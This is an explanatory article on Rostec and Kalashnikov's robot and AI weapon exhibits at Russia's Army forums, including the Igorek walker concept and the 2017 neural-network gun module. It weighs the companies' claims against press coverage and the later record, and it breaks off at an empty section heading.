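# Rostec's AI and robot displays at Russia's Army forums and how they were received

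## Rostec, the Army forum and what an exhibit can show

Rostec is a Russian state corporation that holds hundreds of defence and industrial companies. Between 2015 and 2024, those companies showed robots, drones and weapons labelled as artificial intelligence at the International Military-Technical Forum "Army", an arms show that Russia's Defence Ministry held each summer near Moscow. The best-known exhibit, a two-legged machine shown in 2018 and nicknamed Igorek, did not walk. Critics have called such displays propaganda or spectacle. Whether the critics were right depends on what the companies had built, what they claimed about it at the time, and what became of it later.

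### Rostec and its companies

Rostec's factories make the Armata and T-90 tanks. *Hunting down the haters* (Reiter and Pankratova, 2023) describes its chief executive, Sergey Chemezov, as a former KGB agent and a friend of Vladimir Putin. The broadcaster RFE/RL describes Rostec as a giant conglomerate that makes many of the weapons Russia uses in Ukraine.

Most Rostec exhibits carry the name of a subsidiary group, which the corporation calls a holding. Rostec's *With All Guns Blazing* (2024), the corporation's own account of the last forum, lists the United Aircraft Corporation, Russian Helicopters, the tank builder UVZ, Tecmash, High-Precision Systems, Ruselectronics and Kalashnikov among the holdings with displays there. Kalashnikov, the rifle maker, matters most for the history of the robots. Rostec has a stake in Kalashnikov, which made Igorek and has its own drone company, ZALA.

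Other parts of the group also brought unmanned machines. In 2024 High-Precision Systems showed a tracked carrier called Karakal, and the United Aircraft Corporation showed an unmanned cargo aircraft. "Rostec's robots" are therefore the work of several firms, and a failure at one is weak evidence about the others.

Rostec has also worked hard on its reputation. Reiter and Pankratova, who reported for the news sites Meduza and The Bell, traced a campaign that Rostec waged after the invasion of Ukraine against anonymous Telegram channels critical of it and of Chemezov. The campaign was not about robots, but it is a reason for some caution when a product's only support is friendly Russian coverage.

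### A trade fair with three audiences

The Defence Ministry founded the forum in 2015 and held it at Patriot Park, a military-themed park and exhibition centre at Kubinka, west of Moscow. The company International Congresses and Exhibitions ran it for the ministry. Brahmand's *ARMY 2024* describes a programme of an exhibition, live equipment demonstrations and conferences, spread across the Patriot halls, the Kubinka air base and the Alabino training ground. The forum usually lasted about a week.

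The 2024 Army forum had 1,069 participating organisations and 21,322 items on show, 434 of them foreign, according to its official website, International Military-Technical Forum ARMY. Belarus, Iran, India and China had national displays or company stands. By Rostec's own count, its part grew from more than 450 exhibits on over 5,000 square metres in 2018 to about 1,000 products in 2024. The trade site Army Recognition reported the 2018 figures.

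Rostec also wrote in 2024 that its companies' products traditionally made up the major part of the exposition. The item counts do not clearly support this, since Rostec's 1,000 items are under 5 per cent of the 21,322 total. But the two counts come from different bodies, and neither defines its unit, so a tank and a rifle sight may each count as one item. Rostec's share could have been far higher by floor space or value.

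The first audience was the ministry, as buyer. At Army-2021 it signed 41 contracts worth 500 billion rubles with 27 defence companies, for 1,300 new weapon systems and the refurbishment of 150 old ones, according to Fediushko and Novichkov in *Army 2021*. A deputy minister announced the deals on the third day of the show. The official figure for 2024 was again 500 billion rubles, across more than 16 contracts. Orders of that size presumably took months to negotiate, so the ministry used the forum more to announce its purchases than to choose them. A machine's appearance on a stand is therefore little evidence of whether the army wanted it.

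Foreign customers were the second audience. Rostec's arms exporter, Rosoboronexport, signed deals worth 2 billion euros at Army-2021. Sanctions also gave export promotion a political purpose. Chemezov complained in 2018 that Farnborough and other arms shows had tried to limit Russia's chances to promote its weapons, and he called events on the scale of the Army forum "a major counterbalance to economic sanctions". The organisers counted official military delegations from 83 countries in 2024.

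The third audience was the Russian public. At Army-2023 the reporter Giovanni Pigni watched two children play inside a personnel carrier marked with the letter Z, the emblem of the invasion, and the words "NATO won't pass". Their father had come to show his son the latest achievements of Russian arms (Pigni, 2023, *Russia Showcases New Weaponry, Captured Western Arms at Flagship Military Forum*). The emergencies ministry took its servicemen's families to the forum that year, and its notice of the trip, *Семьи военнослужащих Ногинского СЦ посетили форум «Армия –2023»* (МЧС России, 2023), mentions many game zones and interactive areas alongside the new weapons.

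These audiences had different ways of checking what they saw. A procurement officer can ask for trial data and a foreign delegation can ask for a private demonstration, while a family on a day out has only the machine, the placard and perhaps a television report. The charge of propaganda applies most strongly to what the family sees. The same exhibit could well have been an honest sales proposal to the ministry and theatre for everyone else.

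### How the forum ended

The ministry first planned the tenth edition for 12 to 18 August 2024, then shortened it to 12 to 14 August and made the "special military operation", the official Russian term for the war in Ukraine, its theme. DefenseMirror's *Russia's Army 2024 Arms Fair to Feature "Special Military Operation"* (2024), published six days before the opening, reports that the ministry dropped the air display at Kubinka, the live firing at Alabino, and all cultural and entertainment events. The ministry said that it had "optimized and updated" the format, while DefenseMirror pointed to the growing threat of Ukrainian attacks.

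Accounts differ on when the public lost access to the forum. *Власти третий год подряд не будут проводить ключевую выставку российских вооружений* (2026), a report by The Moscow Times' Russian service, says free entry ended in 2025, when the ministry restricted attendance to specialists. The evidence from the time favours 2024. DefenseMirror wrote before the opening that Army-2024 would admit only business visitors, and *ARMY-2024* (2024), an article in the Asian Defence Journal, reported afterwards that the organisers had sold no tickets to the public. The ministry may have announced the same rule again for 2025, but no forum took place that year.

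On 16 July 2025 the newspaper Izvestia, citing one anonymous source, reported that the ministry had cancelled Army-2025, and the business daily Kommersant soon confirmed this with several defence industry sources. The Moscow Times' *Russia Quietly Cancels Flagship Arms Expo* (2025) adds that the forum had disappeared from Patriot Park's calendar without explanation, although the organisers had earlier claimed bookings from more than 800 companies. The forum had gone ahead even during the Covid-19 pandemic. Three days later the operating company described the event as "rescheduled for a later date", according to the state news agency TASS's *Russia’s Army-2025 event rescheduled for a later time* (2025), but it never took place.

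The authorities gave no reason for the decision in 2025. The Ukrainian outlet Militarnyi linked it to Ukrainian drones, one of which had struck a target inside Patriot Park that May. This explanation is plausible and fits DefenseMirror's remark from the year before. But Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Drones Reach Deep* cites no official or organiser confirming it, and a Ukrainian publication has an interest in promoting it.

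In August 2024, Russian investigators arrested the head of Patriot Park (the forum's venue) and a deputy head of the Defence Ministry's innovations department on suspicion of embezzling state money meant for the park, according to ABC News' *Head of Russian military’s main congress center, a top military official arrested*. Neither Militarnyi nor The Moscow Times tied the case to the cancellation.

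The government then left the forum out of its exhibition plan for 2026. It listed Army-2027 for August 2027 at Kubinka, but an order reported on 12 November 2026 removed it. The same order removed an international helicopter show, according to *Форум "Армия-2027" исключен из плана выставок в России* (Шафирко, 2026), a report on the state television site Vesti. In June the government had already removed the MAKS air show from the 2026 list (Рутковская, *Авиакосмический салон МАКС не состоится в 2026 году*, on the same site). Russia was giving up large arms shows in general, so the end of the Army forum is not evidence of what officials thought of the exhibits.

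### From mock-up to fielded system

A stand at an arms fair can hold an empty shell next to a weapon that troops already use, and both may have fresh paint and a table of specifications. Four stages are enough to sort most of the exhibits:

- A mock-up is a full-size model that shows how a machine would look and need not work. A photograph is enough to establish that one exists.
- A prototype is a working early example, built for testing. The least one would want here is footage or an eyewitness account of the thing moving, flying or firing.
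- A tested system has been through trials with a known place, date and result. The maker's own word that the trials went well is thin evidence. An account from the customer is better, particularly if it admits to faults.
- A fielded system is one that troops use in their ordinary work, and in more than a handful of copies. Deliveries to named units count as evidence, and so do pictures or wreckage from the front.

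Machines do not always go through these steps in order. In wartime, a company may send a prototype to the front before formal trials are over. A dummy on a stand also does not prove that no working version exists, because exhibitors do not bring live missiles into a hall full of visitors. A critic who calls a display spectacle therefore has to show that the company passed off a mock-up as a working machine, or that it promised a product that never appeared.

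Rostec's account of Army-2024 shows how wording can blur the stages. It presents the Yak-130M, an upgraded training and combat aircraft, as the most remarkable novelty of the aviation programme, but uses the future tense for the weapons it "will get", which indicates that the work is unfinished. The status of the S-76, an unmanned cargo aircraft from the United Aircraft Corporation, is less clear. Rostec calls the exhibit a "full-scale specimen" and states in the present tense that it can carry 300 kilograms over 1,000 kilometres. A full-scale specimen might be a mock-up or an aircraft ready to fly, so readers can't tell from the phrase whether those figures were design targets or measurements from a flight with that load.

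A machine can be controlled in three ways. A driver or crew may sit on board. A person at a distance may steer it over a radio or cable link, which is remote control. Or the machine may have some autonomy, meaning that it carries out a specified task, such as steering or picking a target, without a person directing it at that moment. The words "robot" and "unmanned" mean only that nobody is on board, so they apply equally to a remote-controlled cart and a vehicle that finds its own way.

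The Karakal, which Rostec listed as a robot in 2024, is a remote-controlled vehicle that carries 500 kilograms. An operator can drive it from up to 2 kilometres away. Rostec does not claim that it can drive itself, and without that ability someone has to follow it to use its stated range of 150 kilometres on one load of fuel. The Depesha, a small wheeled platform from the same display, can be controlled by radio or by wire. Rostec says this is its main advantage because it makes the platform less vulnerable to jamming. Having both links makes sense given conditions in Ukraine, but it does not involve artificial intelligence.

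Autonomy also has to be judged task by task. Rostec says the Pantsyr-SMD-E, a short-range air defence system at the same forum, automatically assesses the effect of its own fire. That does not establish whether a person chooses the target and gives the order to shoot. When an exhibitor mentions artificial intelligence, it is useful to ask which task the machine does alone and which of the four stages that function has reached, because a vehicle can be in service with thousands of soldiers while its self-driving mode exists on only one test vehicle.

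A visitor at the stand can see a machine's size and whether it has a seat, a gun, a camera or an aerial. A visitor with some technical knowledge can also judge whether the joints and cables look capable of moving the weight. Visitors can't determine range, reliability, price or orders by looking, and software is the hardest thing to judge. A camera that feeds a neural network, a program that learns from examples to recognise patterns such as vehicles in an image, looks the same as a camera that feeds a screen for a human gunner.

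Live demonstrations show somewhat more than static exhibits. A machine that drives across a training ground and hits a target is at least a prototype. But spectators cannot easily tell whether it steered itself or a hidden operator controlled it, and the organisers choose the course, the target and the weather it runs in. Army-2024 had no live firing at Alabino and no air display at Kubinka, so visitors lost most of this limited check.

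## Kalashnikov's Igorek walker and the reaction to it

Kalashnikov's gold-coloured Igorek walker stood outside the company's exhibition hall when Army-2018 opened on 21 August 2018. It was about 4 metres tall and reportedly weighed 4.5 tonnes, with two legs, two long arms ending in pincers, and a cabin with tinted windows for a driver. International Business Times' *Russian 13-Foot Battle Robot Concept Showcased By Arms Manufacturer* (2018) adds that the machine carried no visible weapons or tools and stayed still in the video released by the state-funded broadcaster RT, and that Kalashnikov gave no figures for its speed or the load it could carry.

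Kalashnikov's short description called the machine a concept, meaning a proposal for something the company might build, and said its purpose was to solve "engineering and combat tasks". On the scale from mock-up to fielded system, Igorek was a mock-up.

Kalashnikov did not claim that Igorek had artificial intelligence. The company called it a "controlled" walker, and a machine that drives itself would have little need for a driver's cabin. Kalashnikov did claim AI for another exhibit at that forum, which Bendett (2018) covered at the time in *Russia Is Giving the World a Preview*.

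The machine became known as Igoryok, a pet form of Igor, but the name is not official. According to The Moscow Times' *Kalashnikov Unveils Walking Robot Concept* (2018), a source at Kalashnikov told the Russian news site RBC the name, but the company's press service denied that the machine had one.

### Why a machine like this is hard to build

A two-legged machine can stand still as long as its centre of mass is above the area covered by its feet and the ground between them. When it lifts a foot to step, that area shrinks to the sole of the other foot. All 4.5 tonnes of Igorek would then press on one foot, ankle and hip, with much of that weight high up in the cabin. If the centre of mass were 2.5 metres above the ground, a ten-degree tilt would move it more than 40 centimetres sideways, which could take it past the edge of even a large foot.

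A two-legged machine can stay upright in two ways. A slow walker leans until its weight is over the standing foot before lifting the other one. A faster walker begins to fall and catches itself with the next step, as people do, so it needs sensors and motors that can correct its posture many times a second. Size makes both methods harder. Doubling every dimension of a machine makes it eight times as heavy, but the cross-section of its legs grows only fourfold, so each square centimetre of leg carries twice the load.

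The military news site SOFREP compared Kalashnikov's walker with Atlas, a two-legged robot that the American company Boston Dynamics spent years developing. The walker was much larger and more top-heavy, and its lower half clearly had fewer moving joints. *Science fiction?* concludes that the walker would have to move extremely slowly and could do little to correct its balance. That might be tolerable on a building site, but a combat vehicle also has to stay upright when bullets hit it.

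Other builders have avoided the problem. The Japanese company Sakakibara Kikai made a two-legged vehicle 3.4 metres tall that weighs only about a tonne and, instead of taking steps, shuffles on wheels hidden under its feet at about 1.5 kilometres an hour. Balance is still difficult at human size. In 2025 a Russian humanoid robot not made by Rostec fell over on stage at its launch, as PC Gamer's *Russia unveils humanoid robot to the Rocky theme and it immediately faceplants* recounts.

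Popular Mechanics, as International Business Times reported, suggested that the driver of a military walker would see more of the battlefield from so high up and could cross damaged roads and ground littered with wrecked vehicles. Legs can step over obstacles that stop wheels. But the height also makes the machine easy to see and hit, and 21st Century Tech's *Is Russia’s Military Seriously Considering Deploying Avatar-like Bipedal Walking Robots?* (2018) points out that a two-legged machine falls if it loses one leg. A tracked vehicle with a broken track can't move, but its crew can keep firing.

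Russian army analysts do not seem to have wanted a walker either. *Russian Robotics* (Thomas, 2021), a study for the American research organisation MITRE, summarises a 2019 article in which ground-forces specialists set out their priorities for robots. They mainly wanted to put more firepower on unmanned machines, and their five examples were all armed vehicles without legs.

### The promised prototype

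Army Recognition's *Russian Company Kalashnikov presents concept of engineer robot at Army-2018* (2018) reports that Kalashnikov's press service told TASS the company would bring a working prototype, "capable of moving", to the next Army forum. That forum opened on 25 June 2019, so the company had ten months to turn a motionless shell into a walking vehicle.

Military Times (2018) gave a later date, reporting that an improved version was likely to appear at Army-2020 and citing the Russian news site Meduza. The article is a reprint of a Business Insider story, so the two are not independent evidence for 2020. The company's direct statement to TASS is the better guide to what it promised.

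Kalashnikov's general director, Vladimir Dmitriev, was vaguer in February 2019. When the news agency Interfax asked him about new combat robots, he said the company would show "some headway" at Army-2019. Interfax's *Kalashnikov to present new models of combat robots at Army 2019* (2019) discusses only one robot, Soratnik, an armed unmanned ground vehicle weighing up to seven tonnes, so his answer may have had nothing to do with the walker.

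At Army-2019, Kalashnikov introduced the Lancet loitering munition and announced a family of unmanned ground vehicles based on Soratnik, according to C4ISRNET's *Russia eager to prove recent conflicts improved its robots* (2019). The article surveys the robots at the show, including an owl-shaped drone, but does not mention a walker. The list of new products that Rostec (2019) published on the opening day does not mention one either.

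By August 2020 Kalashnikov had a new chief executive, Dmitry Tarasov, who presented two missiles as the company's latest products (TASS, *Kalashnikov group presents new missile weaponry at Army-2020 forum*, 2020). Novichkov's *Army 2020* (2020), written for the defence publisher Janes, reported that the company's new vehicle that year was a wheeled chassis for air-defence missiles. Rostec (2020) said that about 70 of its products were making their debut, but did not name a walker among them.

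No later showing of Igorek, moving or static, has been found, though there may have been one. Rostec's 2019 list named only eight new products or product families out of more than 1,000 exhibits, so Igorek's absence from it is weak evidence that the machine was not shown. The lack of coverage in the robot press is stronger evidence, because a 4-metre machine that actually walked would have been the most photographed object at the forum. Kalashnikov most likely dropped the idea, though it does not seem to have announced this.

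### Jokes in Russia

Russian social media users began mocking the machine on the first day. They compared it with ED-209, the two-legged police robot in the 1987 film *RoboCop*, and with the walkers in *Star Wars*. One commenter complained that ED-209 was at least heavily armed, while Kalashnikov's version was "just standing there". Others used its outstretched forearms in edited pictures that showed it serving beer, delivering pizza or bringing home the shopping. One post announced a 4.5-tonne robot for "household tasks", which differs from "combat tasks" by only a few letters in Russian. Business Insider India's *The Russian maker of the AK-47 just unveiled a golden robot* (2018) reproduced another post, addressed to the opposition politician Alexei Navalny, and took the joke to be that the machine could carry him away from protests.

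Most of these jokes are on record because RT collected them in a separate article, *'Someone watched too much Robocop'*. RT's first report, *Walker robot concept among Kalashnikov's latest project revelations* (2018), was also unenthusiastic. It describes the design as "obviously in very early stages" and leaves open whether such a machine is feasible.

Sputnik, another state outlet, was less careful. Its story *Kalashnikov Developers Showcase Humanoid Combat Robot* (2018) calls the exhibit an "impressive gigantic invention" and does not mention that the robot stood still. But it gives the robot only two sentences before moving on to a rifle, an electric car and a motorcycle.

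No named Russian military analyst is known to have commented on Igorek. The recorded Russian reaction comes from news outlets and people making jokes, so it's hard to tell whether specialists were embarrassed, amused or uninterested.

### Alarm and ridicule in the West

Some Western outlets presented the machine as a threat. Carbone (2018), in *Russian weapons company unveils 13-foot tall 'gold killer robot'*, described it for Fox News as a "walking killer robot". Euronews' *Kalashnikov unveils new walking army robot* (2018) reported that the company had "launched" it, without mentioning that it did not walk. *Russia’s latest terrifying weapon is basically the bad robot from 'Robocop'*, from the British lifestyle site Shortlist, is mostly jokes but calls the idea of later models that run and shoot "quite a terrifying one".

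The design magazine Dezeen made the most obvious mistake. In an article about Kalashnikov's electric car, it described an "immobile robot which can operate without human assistance". The robot was immobile, but nothing in the company's statement supports the claim that it could operate without human assistance, and the driver's cabin contradicts it.

The alarming claims that the machine was bulletproof and could hold weapons rest on one source, the Daily Mail. Szoldra (2018), in *Kalashnikov Unveils A ‘Killer Robot’ That Could Easily Be Destroyed By Ewoks*, and Business Insider both credited it for them. The company's published statement, as other outlets quoted it, mentioned neither armour nor guns. Dmitriev did speak to the Daily Mail, so the claims may have come from Kalashnikov.

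Dmitriev also told the Daily Mail that the robot was "only a demonstration of the path we are planning on following". Carbone's Fox News article quoted this in full, so anyone who read past the headline would have learned that the killer robot was a statement of intent. Dmitriev also predicted demand for "anthropomorphic automatic movable systems". "Automatic" was the closest the company came to claiming autonomy, and it referred to a future market.

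Other Western writers immediately questioned whether the machine could walk. Gizmodo's *Russian Arms Maker Reveals Mecha 'Concept'* (2018) says that it looked like "just a statue" and that building a concept walker is quite different from building one that walks. Szoldra, writing for the military news site Task & Purpose, noted that Kalashnikov's own video didn't show the machine moving and wondered whether it was "a giant paperweight".

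### Rogoway's attack on the press

The angriest response came from Tyler Rogoway, editor-in-chief of the defence site The War Zone, who mainly criticised other journalists. In *Russia Proved How Stupid Western Media Is At Defense Reporting*, Rogoway calls Igorek a publicity stunt with almost no military use, far beyond anything Russia could build. Rogoway says reporters treated it as news because it looked like a film robot and would bring in readers, and calls this "straight-up malpractice". The article also argues that Moscow has "actively played the western press" and runs several information warfare campaigns at any time, and that a steady stream of impossible weapons has persuaded Western media that Russia is building a robot army.

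There is good evidence that Igorek was a publicity stunt. The machine did not move, came without performance figures, and stood where visitors would photograph it. Kalashnikov had also been promoting its brand at the forum for some time. Its pavilion there opened in 2016 with full-scale models of equipment, a virtual shooting gallery, a fan zone and a shop, according to ATO.ru's *50 exhibits of Kalashnikov* (2016).

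Kalashnikov's CV-1 electric car is a close parallel. The company modelled the car's looks on a Soviet car of 1973 and announced it as a competitor to Tesla, but its spokeswoman could not name a specific advantage over Tesla's cars when a reporter asked, according to Dezeen's *Kalashnikov unveils prototype electric car to "keep up" with Tesla*. Car makers show concept cars to get attention, and Kalashnikov, a weapons maker, seems to have shown Igorek for the same reason.

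Rogoway's claim that Western media "bought right in" is weaker. Fox News, Euronews and Dezeen did to varying degrees, but Gizmodo, Task & Purpose and SOFREP all doubted that the machine worked, and Military Times warned at the end of its report that Russian claims about hardware often do not hold up. A fairer complaint would be that nearly everyone covered the machine, because mocking reports spread the pictures as well as alarmed ones did and also gave Kalashnikov the attention it wanted.

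To show that the display was deliberate information warfare rather than a marketing stunt, one would want evidence that officials ordered or timed it to mislead foreigners, such as a leaked instruction or an insider's account. At a minimum, one would want to see state media pushing the same false claim together. Rogoway offers neither, and the coverage suggests there was no campaign to frighten the West with the walker. RT questioned whether it was feasible and then published the jokes about it, and Kalashnikov's head told a British newspaper that it was only a demonstration.

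Ordinary salesmanship explains the display well enough. In 2019, Chemezov credited Russia's arms export figures partly to "active marketing through such platforms as the Army Forum". Alexander Mikheev, the head of Rosoboronexport, spoke more bluntly in a Rostec statement (2019) of exhibitions that brought his company "the maximum monetization". Officials may also have been opportunistic, enjoying the foreign headlines and seeing no reason to correct them.

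A stronger example of the public being misled, unrelated to Rostec, came later in 2018. The state channel Russia-24 showed a "hi-tech robot" at a youth event that was actually a man in a costume from a company called Show Robots. Futurism reported that the broadcast never made this clear. The organisers denied having tried to pass the costume off as real. Kalashnikov did not go that far with Igorek, a mock-up that it called a concept. The fair criticism of the company is that it promised a moving prototype within a year and apparently never produced one.

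### The rider robot and the battle suit

The "constant stream" of unfeasible weapons that Rogoway describes includes machines from different makers, which weakens the idea of a single campaign. One is a humanoid robot that rode a quad bike in front of Putin in January 2015. It was shown at TsNIITochMash, a Rostec weapons research institute, but the Advanced Research Foundation, a military research agency similar to America's DARPA, developed it with the company Android Technics.

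Rogoway calls the robot on the quad bike a "remote controlled robotic dummy on a scooter". An officer in a sensor suit did control it from a safe distance, according to Carscoops, but it was a working prototype, unlike Igorek. It drove the quad bike at walking pace and hit a target with all five shots from a pistol. The Moscow Times' *Putin Meets Russia's New Terminator-Style Robot Warrior* (2015) found its combat use unclear. The newspaper's *Russia's Terminator-Style Killer Robot to Learn to Run* (2015) reported that the foundation's head then promised it would run and complete an obstacle course by the end of 2015, so Kalashnikov was not alone in setting short deadlines.

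The battle suit that Rogoway dismisses as "just a costume" did come from Rostec. TsNIITochMash designed it with the Kinetika prototyping centre at a Moscow university and showed it there in June 2017. Oleg Chikarev, a deputy head of weapons systems at TsNIITochMash, told RT that the display was "our vision of the suit we would like to develop", a remark that The Washington Times (2017) repeated. Rostec, however, announced that the partners "have developed" a new-generation combat suit with a digital helmet and a titanium exoskeleton, a worn frame that helps to carry loads. This wording presented a design study as a finished product, whereas Chikarev's description matches Rogoway's judgement.

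Rogoway also mentions a "cloaking system" for the suit, presumably the colour-changing camouflage that Rostec brought to Army-2018. Shortly before its unveiling, SOFREP noted that the developer had released no picture or video of it working. International Business Times later reported that Rostec had demonstrated it at the forum, but gave no details of what visitors saw.

The same institute also showed a passive exoskeleton at Army-2018, made with a company called GB Engineering. It is a carbon-fibre frame of levers and joints with no motor or battery, weighs 4 to 8 kilograms and helps a soldier carry up to 50 kilograms. Rostec (2018) said that special units of the Defence and Interior ministries had tested it in real operations in 2017 and 2018. This is the maker's own claim, but it has some outside support. The Digital Forensic Research Lab, an American group that checks claims against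 public images, compared a photograph allegedly taken in Syria in 2017 with the exoskeleton shown at Army-2019 in *Russian Exoskeletons on the Fast Track to the Battlefield*. It identified both as the K-2 model, with small differences in colour, joints and material, and judged the earlier one to be a prototype.

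## The "neural network" weapons of 2017 and 2018

Kalashnikov made its boldest claim about artificial intelligence a year before it showed Igorek. On 5 July 2017 its communications director, Sofiya Ivanova, told TASS that the company had developed a "fully automated combat module" (a powered gun mount with sensors) and planned to show it at Army-2017 in August. Neural networks enabled the module to "identify targets and make decisions", according to TASS's *Kalashnikov gunmaker develops combat module based on artificial intelligence* (2017). Ivanova promised a range of neural-network products "in the imminent future".

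The announcement was a few sentences long and gave no test results or performance figures. It named no customer and, most importantly, did not specify who would decide to fire.

### From camera image to shot

An automatic gun has to get through five steps:

1. It takes in images, usually from a daylight camera and a thermal camera.
2. It finds objects in each image and classifies them, for instance as people or vehicles.
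3. It tracks each object from one image to the next, so that one moving truck does not count as twenty trucks.
4. It aims. If a bullet needs 1.5 seconds to arrive and the truck is moving at 10 metres a second, the gun has to point 15 metres ahead of it.
5. It asks a person to confirm the shot, or it fires.

Neural networks help most with finding and classifying objects. Fire-control computers could calculate an aiming point long before gun turrets used neural networks.

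Ivanova's phrase "identify targets" refers to the classification. "Fully automated" suggests that the module also tracked targets and aimed at them. "Make decisions" could mean anything from highlighting an object on an operator's screen to opening fire.

The difference matters because recognition software makes mistakes. Suppose a camera sends the network ten images a second, day and night, and the network wrongly detects a person in one image in 100,000. That produces eight or nine false alarms a day. If an operator has to confirm each shot, a false alarm wastes a few seconds, but without an operator the machine gun could fire at a bush.

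*Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) in November 2017, found that the use of machine learning in weapons had not gone beyond experimental research. This was mainly because developers lacked good training data for targeting and could not predict how a network would react to scenes unlike those it had learned from. Kalashnikov could have been ahead of everyone else, but only if it had solved both problems or accepted the risk.

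### What reporters had to go on

Press coverage in July 2017 relied on Ivanova's statement and some company pictures. Defense One's *Russian Weapons Maker To Build AI-Directed Guns* reported that the module could "identify and shoot at its targets" and attributed this to Ivanova, but TASS's English report of her words does not mention shooting. Defense One presented the module as a sign that the United States and Russia were on "wildly different paths to autonomy".

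Defense One had fairly solid evidence for the American path. It cited recent statements by defence officials and a 2012 Pentagon directive that, by its account, forbade machines to take lethal action without human supervision. For Russia, it cited Ivanova's announcement, a 2014 statement by missile-force officers about armed sentry robots, and an American official's hypothesis that authoritarian governments distrust people and so prefer automation. It was comparing an American policy with a Russian sales announcement. To its credit, it also quoted the analyst Sergey Denisentsev, who had said that new products such as robots would need "strong promotional effort" to find buyers.

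Patrick Lin of California Polytechnic State University told Vice that the neural-network claim was vague, since it could mean that the module recognised any human being or only an enemy carrying a weapon. He argued that an unpredictable gun has little value "unless you want to simply shoot at everything within its range". This is a good reason to doubt the module's usefulness in combat, even if the software worked. Vice's *How Worried Should You Be About the AK-47 Company’s New Killer Robots?* (2017) also cites Russia's slowness in fielding armed drones, which is much weaker evidence about a gun turret. Peter W. Singer, who wrote a book on military robots, told Vice that the system was "without a doubt" not fully autonomous, but offered no evidence about the module itself. Kalashnikov did not answer questions from Vice or Defense One.

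Other outlets invoked the *Terminator* films. The National Interest's *The Company That Built the AK-47 Is Developiong a Real Life 'Terminator'* (2017) describes "robot guns that learn and kill all on their own". Task & Purpose (2017) ran the same text under a plainer headline, so the two are one report. New Atlas' *Kalashnikov’s new autonomous weapons and the “Terminator conundrum”* takes its title from a Pentagon nickname for the debate over machines that kill without human approval. It warns that Russia was about to demonstrate "actual autonomous combat robots", but acknowledges that the announcement was too brief to show what Kalashnikov had made. Its picture captions note that the weapons still seemed to have human controls.

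Details changed as the story spread. The Washington Examiner's *AK-47 maker fields robotic, AI gun system for Russians* (2017) described the company as "fielding" a weapon it had only promised to exhibit, while Vice News' *Russian weapons maker Kalashnikov developing killer AI robots* (2017) described the gun mount as a range of "autonomous combat drones". Vice News identified PK-series Kalashnikov machine guns in the company's images. Defense One, perhaps looking at a different picture, estimated the gun's calibre at about 25 millimetres, which would make it a light cannon.

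Kalashnikov's wording was ordinary for the industry. The Dutch peace organisation PAX found that arms producers had for years used "autonomous" as a positive label in marketing, and that some applied it to products that were only automated. PAX's *Slippery Slope* (2021) draws no conclusions about how autonomous any product was, because companies do not publish enough technical information. The July 2017 announcement does not support such a conclusion either.

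### Army-2017 and the argument from secrecy

Sergei Shoigu, then defence minister, inspected the module in Kalashnikov's pavilion at the forum on 22 August and "tested" it along with a new machine gun, according to TASS's *Russian defense chief tests new neural network-based combat module* (2017). TASS gave no details of the test. The exhibit was probably more than an empty shell, but his test is not evidence that the network could pick out a target.

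Vladimir Dmitriev, then Kalashnikov's deputy head for marketing and sales, said in a company video that once the network had recognised a potential target it could "make a decision on how to act". The turret could work under remote control or independently. The gun blog The Truth About Guns took this to mean that the turret shot people without human intervention, a natural reading but not quite what Dmitriev had said.

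Three days before the opening, Kalashnikov's chief executive, Alexei Krivoruchko, had told TASS that the company could not show everything openly. He added, "I can assure you that the technology is used successfully." He hoped serial production would begin in 2018 (DefenseMirror, *Kalashnikov To Begin Production Of Combat Module Using Neural Network Technologies*, 2017).

Krivoruchko may have been telling the truth. A company with good targeting software would have sound reasons to hide the software's detection range and what causes it to make errors, but a company with half-finished software would also prefer not to show it. If both companies were equally likely to cite secrecy, say in eight cases out of ten, then Kalashnikov's secrecy would not be evidence that its software worked or that it was fake.

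Kalashnikov could have provided better evidence without revealing its software by letting visitors choose the targets in a demonstration. The ministry could also have published a trial result or a contract. Secrecy becomes a weaker excuse over time, because a company can hide a program for years but would find it harder to hide hundreds of gun mounts on vehicles and at bases.

### Whether production followed

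The module was not in serial production by late October 2018, when Russia Beyond's *Russian AI robots and acoustic military tech* reported that the manufacturer was still testing it. This is hard to reconcile with Krivoruchko's assurance fourteen months earlier, unless by "used successfully" he meant in the company's own tests.

By this time Kalashnikov was describing the weapon much more fully. It said the weapon carried a 12.7-millimetre machine gun and could rank its targets, for example by targeting a loaded personnel carrier before individual soldiers. The operator could switch the AI off and shoot manually while the software marked targets on the screen. Ivanova had left open whether the AI itself decided to fire, but the company's description, which Army Recognition published with a photograph from Army-2018, said that it "makes a decision about opening fire". Defense One had gone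 beyond the company's words in 2017, but it had correctly guessed what the company would later claim.

According to the same description, the network could label an object as a person or a machine and could ignore animals, which partly answers Lin's question about what it recognised. The description does not explain how the network would tell a soldier from a civilian, or a Russian from an enemy. This would matter a great deal in a village or on a moving front. It may not matter much around a closed military site, since nobody is supposed to be there, and guarding a perimeter was the use Kalashnikov suggested.

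Kalashnikov also told Russia Beyond that "self-learning algorithms" constantly extended the module's database of targets. This claim is harder to believe. A network learns to recognise vehicles by comparing its answers with correct labels, and nobody supplies those labels in the field. If the software did keep changing after delivery, the army would be using a different version from the one it had tested and accepted. SIPRI warned that such a system may learn something its makers never intended unless they freeze the learning before deployment.

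No later report of serial production is known. Some military orders are secret, so Kalashnikov may have produced some of the weapons, but the promised date passed without any public sign of a buyer. Kalashnikov has since advertised an anti-drone system, REDUT-UR, that ranks and tracks targets before destroying them with unguided missiles, according to Unmanned Airspace. In May 2025 another Russian maker, NPO Elektromashina, said it was adding AI to its Okhotnik and Narval gun modules so that they could recognise enemy equipment and alert the operator, www1.ru (2025) reported. This function is more modest than the one Kalashnikov announced in 2017, yet Elektromashina was still describing it as work in progress eight years later.

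### The 20-tonne robot that stayed away

In an interview in early 2017, published as TASS's *Russia's Kalashnikov arms producer to build 20-tonne reconnaissance and attack robot*, Krivoruchko said that a 20-tonne robot was in development and "up and running". He also hoped to bring a family of combat vehicles to Army-2017, in different sizes and able to work as a team. In May, TASS reported that the 20-tonne robot was in test runs, with trials to follow in 2018.

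On 19 August Krivoruchko said the company would not show the robot at the forum "for certain reasons" but would present it later in the year. He described it as "at the stage of the plant assembly", in the words of TASS (2017). A machine does not normally go from test runs back to assembly. The discrepancy may be innocent, since "up and running" could have referred to the project and the test runs to some component. Even so, the robot appeared further from completion in August than in the spring.

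No later showing or trial of the 20-tonne robot is known. There is less public evidence for it than for Igorek, which was at least shown on camera. IBTimes UK's *Russian army expo 2017* (2017) repeated the promise in an article about weapons that could "think, decide, and attack on their own".

### The "single information space" of 2018

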